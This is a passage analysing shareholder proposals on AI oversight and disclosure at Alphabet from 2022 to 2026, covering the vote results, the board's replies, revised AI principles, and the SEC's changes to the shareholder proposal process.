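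Alphabet already published one number of this kind, YouTube's Violative View Rate, which estimates the percentage of views that go to videos that break YouTube's rules. It measures a failure without showing people how to get a forbidden video past the filters, which weakens the board's claim that further disclosure would be harmful. But it also supports the board's claim that the company was already disclosing useful information, at least about YouTube.

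Other kinds of disclosure do carry a real risk of manipulation. If Google published the exact signals it uses to rank pages or detect fraudulent ads, spammers would exploit them, harming users as well as shareholders. Google's ad targeting methods are also commercially valuable, and of Trillium's three suggestions they come closest to a trade secret, while an overall error rate would reveal much less.

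Google can publish totals without compromising any individual's privacy. But to check whether a system makes more mistakes about Black users than white ones, somebody has to know or guess the users' race, and Google says it bars advertisers from personalising ads by race. The discrimination that Trillium was most worried about is therefore the hardest to measure without collecting sensitive data. An independent auditor working with a limited sample could reduce the privacy risk, but Trillium did not ask for one.

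Error rates could mislead investors too if management alone decides what counts as an error, since it can choose a flattering definition. Trillium's wording allowed this. Even so, the board objected mostly to detailed technical disclosure, and those objections don't justify withholding aggregate results. Trillium had the better case for a modest version of its request.

### The votes

Trillium Asset Management's *Alphabet, Inc* (2022) gives the first result as 19% of all votes and 56% of outsiders' votes. The 56% figure is right only if insiders cast about two-thirds of all votes, well above the founders' share of the voting power. As at Facebook in 2019, low turnout among outsiders may explain much of that difference.

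In 2023 support slipped to 17.02%, with about 2.18 billion votes in favour and 10.62 billion against, according to Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023). Under Trillium's assumption from the year before, this would be about half of the independent vote. The usual formula, with the founders' 2026 share of the voting power, gives about 36%. At the same meeting, about 8.87 billion votes went against a proposal to give every share one vote. If those included all the insiders' votes, at most 55% of outside votes supported Trillium.

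Three other proposals that year, on lobbying, targeted advertising and YouTube's compliance with online safety laws, each received about 18%. Many of the same investors probably voted for all four, so the result is better evidence of a general demand for disclosure at Alphabet than of support for Trillium's particular request. The Italian fund manager Anima, one investor that did give its reasons, wanted Alphabet to report on how it was handling biases in its algorithms, according to PRI's *Improving Algorithmic Systems Disclosures at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

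This time the proposal won more than the 15% of votes it needed to be filed a third time, but Trillium chose instead to ask who on Alphabet's board was responsible for overseeing AI.

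## The 2024 proposal that Alphabet's board oversee AI, and what followed

At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2024, Trillium asked shareholders to support Item 11, a proposal to make one board committee responsible for AI. Trillium's global equity fund filed the proposal, and the co-filers included the Catholic investor Mercy Investment Services and two communities of Benedictine nuns. They wanted the board to amend the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter so that its stated purpose included overseeing the company's AI activities and "ensuring management's comprehensive and complete implementation of its AI Principles".

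Google published the AI Principles in 2018. The text of Item 11 in Alphabet's proxy statement (Alphabet, 2024) lists seven of them, including avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and being accountable to people. Google also named uses of AI it would not pursue, such as technologies likely to cause overall harm. Trillium doubted that management was keeping these promises, and it could not tell how the board settled conflicts between them and the company's financial goals.

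### What a line in a charter changes

The audit committee could already ask questions about AI under its existing charter, and the board said it was doing so. Adding AI to the charter would mainly change who is accountable for overseeing it. Each committee of Alphabet's board assesses every year how well it has met its obligations, so the audit committee's members would have to consider how well they had overseen AI. Managers would know which directors to take a problem to, and shareholders who thought the board had neglected AI could vote against those directors instead of guessing who was responsible.

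A charter can't make directors competent or curious, though. Trillium's wording set no minimum number of reviews, whereas Facebook's 2018 charter had required a yearly discussion of each new subject. Trillium's wording was also too strict in one respect, because part-time directors can check whether management takes a set of principles seriously, but they can't ensure "complete" implementation of a promise as broad as being socially beneficial.

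### Trillium's arguments

Trillium Asset Management made its full case in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*, a letter dated 8 May 2024 that names Kron as the contact.

The main precedent was again Microsoft, whose board had put "responsible artificial intelligence" in the charter of its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Kron had praised this kind of committee in 2018, but Trillium wanted Alphabet to give AI oversight to its audit committee. At Facebook, Kron and Pearce had argued that an audit committee has too much other work to concentrate on such risks. Trillium probably chose the audit committee because it already covered privacy and human rights at Alphabet, and because amending a charter is a smaller request than creating a committee.

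Trillium pointed to a series of troubled product launches as evidence that Alphabet needed more oversight. In 2023 Bloomberg reported, citing 18 current and former workers, that Google was giving its ethical commitments less priority as it raced to keep up with competitors. That September Google connected its chatbot Bard to users' email and documents, and a prominent commentator called the result "a mess". In early 2024 Google's newer Gemini system produced historically absurd pictures of people, which chief executive Sundar Pichai called "completely unacceptable".

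These cases show that Google was releasing products before they were ready, but they are weaker evidence that it was ignoring its principles. The Gemini pictures, which included racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, apparently came from a clumsy attempt to follow one of those principles, avoiding bias. A board committee would probably not have caught the faulty pictures before the launch. It could more plausibly have asked afterwards why several launches in a row had gone wrong, and whether staff who wanted a delay had been able to get one.

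Trillium worried more broadly that Alphabet put market demands above its principles, and it mentioned OpenAI as another company under the same pressures. OpenAI's example is discouraging because its nonprofit board, which had a formal duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days after staff and investors revolted. Alphabet's directors would be in an even weaker position, since the founders can replace them. A line in the charter might make the directors discuss a conflict between safety and profit, but it would not give them the power to insist on safety.

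Trillium also measured Alphabet against three forms of AI oversight that ISS, the proxy adviser, had described as acceptable:

- the full board or a committee is responsible for AI, or at least considers it during the year;
- at least one director has expertise in AI;
- the company has an AI ethics board or something similar.

Trillium wrote that Alphabet appeared to meet none of these, "outside of various unsupported assertions" in the board's reply. The exception matters because the board had stated that it discussed AI regularly and extensively, which would satisfy the first item on the list if true. The board also included Google's two founders and John Hennessy, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Trillium could fairly complain that Alphabet offered little proof of its oversight, but not that the company failed to meet the criteria.

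In the letter, Trillium suggested that directors might be resisting a named duty because it would make them easier to sue. It offered no evidence of this motive and said only that it "may potentially" explain their opposition. It is also unclear whether the duty would have that effect. Under Delaware law, which governs Alphabet, shareholders who sue over failed oversight generally have to show bad faith, for example that directors made no attempt to set up a system of oversight or knowingly ignored its warnings. A line in the charter could help shareholders show that directors knew AI was important. But it could also help directors show that a system existed, which might be a reason for them to want the duty in writing. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, partly because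 no board committee oversaw food safety.

One argument in the proposal does not depend on Alphabet's share price. Many shareholders own a slice of the whole market, so if Alphabet's AI harms other businesses or the wider economy, their other investments lose value. The logic is sound, and it gives them a reason to want more caution than the founders, whose wealth is concentrated in Alphabet. However, these investors also gain when Alphabet's AI makes other companies more productive, and Trillium did not estimate either effect.

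It does not seem to have persuaded the investors it fits best. BlackRock and Vanguard together held about 909 million votes, and the proposal received 935 million votes in favour, so it is very unlikely that both supported it.

### Alphabet's reply and the vote

The board replied that the full board was ultimately responsible for AI risk, and that the audit committee regularly received management's reports on new AI technology. It said that AI could affect every kind of risk in the committee's charter, from finance to child safety, and that broad categories let the committee adapt as risks changed. It argued that naming AI was therefore unnecessary and "would provide no incremental benefit to our stockholders". It added that whether the charter named a subject did not indicate how much attention the committee gave it.

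This is a reasonable account of how a board can oversee AI without a special mandate. But if the committee was already doing the work, writing it down would have taken very little effort, and the board did not identify any harm in doing so. EdenTree, a British fund manager, gave this as a reason for voting in favour, according to PRI. The board also relied heavily on internal reviews of AI products but, as Trillium pointed out in its letter, did not mention that Google was restructuring its main internal AI ethics team, which had lost its leader that January.

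Alphabet's position on charters was also inconsistent. In opposing another proposal on the same ballot, which asked for an assessment of how targeted advertising affected human rights, Alphabet assured shareholders that responsibility for human rights was "specifically codified in the Audit Committee Charter". It apparently considered a written duty good evidence of oversight in that case, but treated the lack of one for AI as unimportant.

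Item 11 received 7.40% of the vote. Alphabet's Form 8-K records about 935 million votes in favour and 11,693 million against. Directors and executives held about 7,753 million votes. If they cast all of them against the proposal, the formula for the independent vote gives:

935 million votes in favour / (12,628 million votes cast − 7,753 million insider votes) = 19%

This is an estimate, because Alphabet does not publish how insiders voted. The estimate rises to about 24% if one also excludes everyone else with ten-vote shares, such as former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

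Both figures were low for that meeting. A proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation received 17.6% of the vote, or about 46% of the independent vote by the same method, and the proposal on targeted advertising received 18.6%, or about 48% of the independent vote. Outside investors were clearly worried about Alphabet's AI, but far fewer of them wanted to tell the board how to organise its committees. Trillium's requests for disclosure about algorithms had also received much more support in the two previous years.

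### New principles and new charters

In February 2025 Google replaced its AI Principles with a shorter, more general set and dropped its list of uses it would not pursue, which had ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Alphabet had cited that list to shareholders in 2024, including a promise not to build technologies whose purpose violated accepted principles of human rights. The new text replaces that ban with a reference to human rights as something Google's oversight should take into account.

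The revision exposed a gap in Item 11, which would have required the committee to make sure that management followed the principles but would not have stopped management from rewriting them. With a named committee, shareholders would at least have known whom to ask about the change.

In October 2025 Alphabet's board created a separate Risk and Compliance Committee. It also removed the mention of civil and human rights that it had added to the committee charters in 2020. Alphabet had offered that language as proof of oversight only 18 months earlier. By the board's own reasoning, the directors may still be paying as much attention to human rights as before.

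SHARE, a Canadian organisation that represents institutional investors, filed a new proposal for the 2026 meeting jointly with the American fund manager Parnassus and the Danish pension fund PFA. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* gives the text. SHARE wanted the audit committee to oversee responsible AI and AI's risks to human rights, and to discuss anything it considered significant with the full board. This request was more practical than Trillium's, because directors can't guarantee that a policy is completely implemented, but they can discuss it.

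The board answered that it had technical expertise and now had a Risk and Compliance Committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a vendor of SEC filing data, attributes the new committee to SHARE's proposal. This looks mistaken, since the proposal's text includes a complaint about the October charter changes. A better explanation is that Alphabet had agreed earlier in 2025 to set up such a committee to settle a shareholder lawsuit over its compliance with competition law.

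SHARE's proposal received 3.7% of the vote, or about 10% of the independent vote by the method used for Item 11. Glass Lewis suggests this was because investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proponent has found a clear problem and a sensible solution, and because they may worry that audit committees already have too much to do.

Deference to boards fits the 2024 results, when investors preferred reports to charter amendments. It doesn't explain why support then fell by half, since SHARE's wording was less demanding than Trillium's. Support for a report on AI misinformation at Alphabet also fell by about half, from 17.6% to 9.3%, so most of the decline probably had little to do with charters. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% support in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. These averages somewhat exaggerate the change because the mix of proposals changed;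 one 2026 proposal, for a worker-oriented AI council at Amazon, received 0.001%. But large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard had also become less willing to support environmental and social proposals generally.

The concern about overworked committees is more specific to this request. Alphabet's audit committee met thirteen times in 2025. The Risk and Compliance Committee has the same three members, so giving it oversight of AI would not have reduced their workload unless Alphabet appointed other directors to it.

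Before the vote, SHARE (2026) argued that Alphabet was falling behind its peers. It named six companies that had given a board committee responsibility for AI, including Microsoft, Cisco and Meta. Trillium's 2024 letter had named only Microsoft. The longer list makes it harder to argue that assigning this responsibility is unworkable, although it doesn't show that those companies handle AI any better. Meta's inclusion is striking because Trillium had long pressed its board to take responsibility for social harms.

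### Trillium turns to data centres

Item 11 received the 5% support it needed to be resubmitted, but Trillium's next vote on AI at Alphabet was about the electricity that AI uses. Alphabet has promised to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030 and to run entirely on carbon-free energy, matched hour by hour, but by 2024 its emissions had risen 51%. PRI's *Enhanced Disclosure of Climate Transition Plans* gives the text of Trillium's 2026 proposal, which asked for a report on how the company would keep these promises despite the demands of its AI data centres.

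Like Item 11, the proposal held Alphabet to its own commitments. The climate commitments are much easier to check because they include numbers and a deadline. Trillium also asked for a report, which investors tend to prefer to a change in the board's structure.

Andrea Ranger, one of Trillium's directors of shareholder advocacy, was the public voice of this campaign. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) quotes her saying that "tech giants risk undermining their climate commitments" in the AI race. Other investors filed the same request at Amazon and Meta. All three boards replied that they already disclosed enough about climate.

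Trillium Asset Management's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Advocacy Impact Report* (2026) reports support at Alphabet of 7.4% of all votes and 19.6% of the independent vote. These figures nearly match those for Item 11, but they come from a separate vote two years later, when such proposals generally received less support. The same request received 18.4% at Amazon, which has no ten-vote shares, so Trillium's estimate for Alphabet's outside investors seems realistic.

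Kron was much less visible in this period. His 2025 interview with IR Magazine was about how shareholder proposals work. Trillium Asset Management's *Trillium Newsroom* lists fifteen items from February to November 2026, and none has his name or AI oversight in its title. The closest is a call for Starbucks to restore independent board oversight of labour relations, which applies the idea behind Item 11 to another subject.

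### The SEC stops refereeing

By then Trillium also had to fight to get its proposals on the ballot. A company that wanted to leave out a proposal used to ask SEC staff to confirm that they would not object. The proponent could argue back, and the staff would usually take a side. On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering most of these requests for the coming season, as BCLP's *SEC Completes Its Exit from 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal Debates* (2026) explains. They made an exception for disputes about state law. They also offered a letter of non-objection to any company that said it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, without checking whether it did.

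On 14 August 2026 the staff ended the exception and the letters. A company must still give its reasons to the SEC and the proponent at least 80 days before it files its proxy statement, but nobody at the SEC will rule on them. A proponent who disagrees can go to court or put pressure on the company directly.

The effect depended on the company. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four of them still reached a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached a vote. Alphabet tried to exclude only one that year, and Meta tried to exclude none.

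Trillium encountered the new policy at BJ's Wholesale Club, an American retailer. In 2022, BJ's set a target for cutting emissions, which it abandoned in 2024. Trillium's proposal for stronger action won 30.4% of the vote in 2025. When Trillium filed it again, BJ's asked the SEC for a letter of non-objection.

Trillium threatened BJ's with a campaign under the company's own bylaws. It prepared an independent proxy solicitation, in which a shareholder sends out its own voting forms and collects the votes, for the climate proposal and four others. Faced with a public fight over all five, BJ's agreed in March to print the one its shareholders had already seen, according to Trillium Asset Management's *With Protections for Shareholders Under Pressure, Trillium Takes Innovative Action* (2026).

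Two days before the annual meeting, BJ's asked Trillium to withdraw the proposal. Trillium did so the next day, in exchange for regular discussions, a meeting with a director and a report on how BJ's would reduce its emissions. BJ's did not promise to restore its target.

The threat worked partly because BJ's had reason to fear the vote. At Alphabet or Meta, the founders could defeat all five proposals, so the company would risk embarrassment but not a loss. Trillium also acknowledges that such methods can be expensive and slow, so the small investors Kron defended at the SEC in 2018 cannot use them.

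Trillium's 2024 letter on Item 11 was an exempt solicitation. In January 2026 the SEC barred most shareholders from filing these in its public database, according to As You Sow, which helped launch a website where they can publish such letters instead.

The SEC's September 2026 plan to abolish Rule 14a-8 would make the bylaw route more important and probably harder to use. Many shareholders let management cast their votes, and the SEC proposes to give companies more freedom in casting those votes on proposals that come up at the meeting but are not in the company's own materials. Unless these shareholders opted out, management could vote their shares against a campaign like the one Trillium prepared at BJ's. Public comments were due by 20 November, according to Progressive Secretary's *TAKE ACTION*, and the plan was still pending when Behar (2026) wrote about it in *As You Sow CEO* on 2 December.
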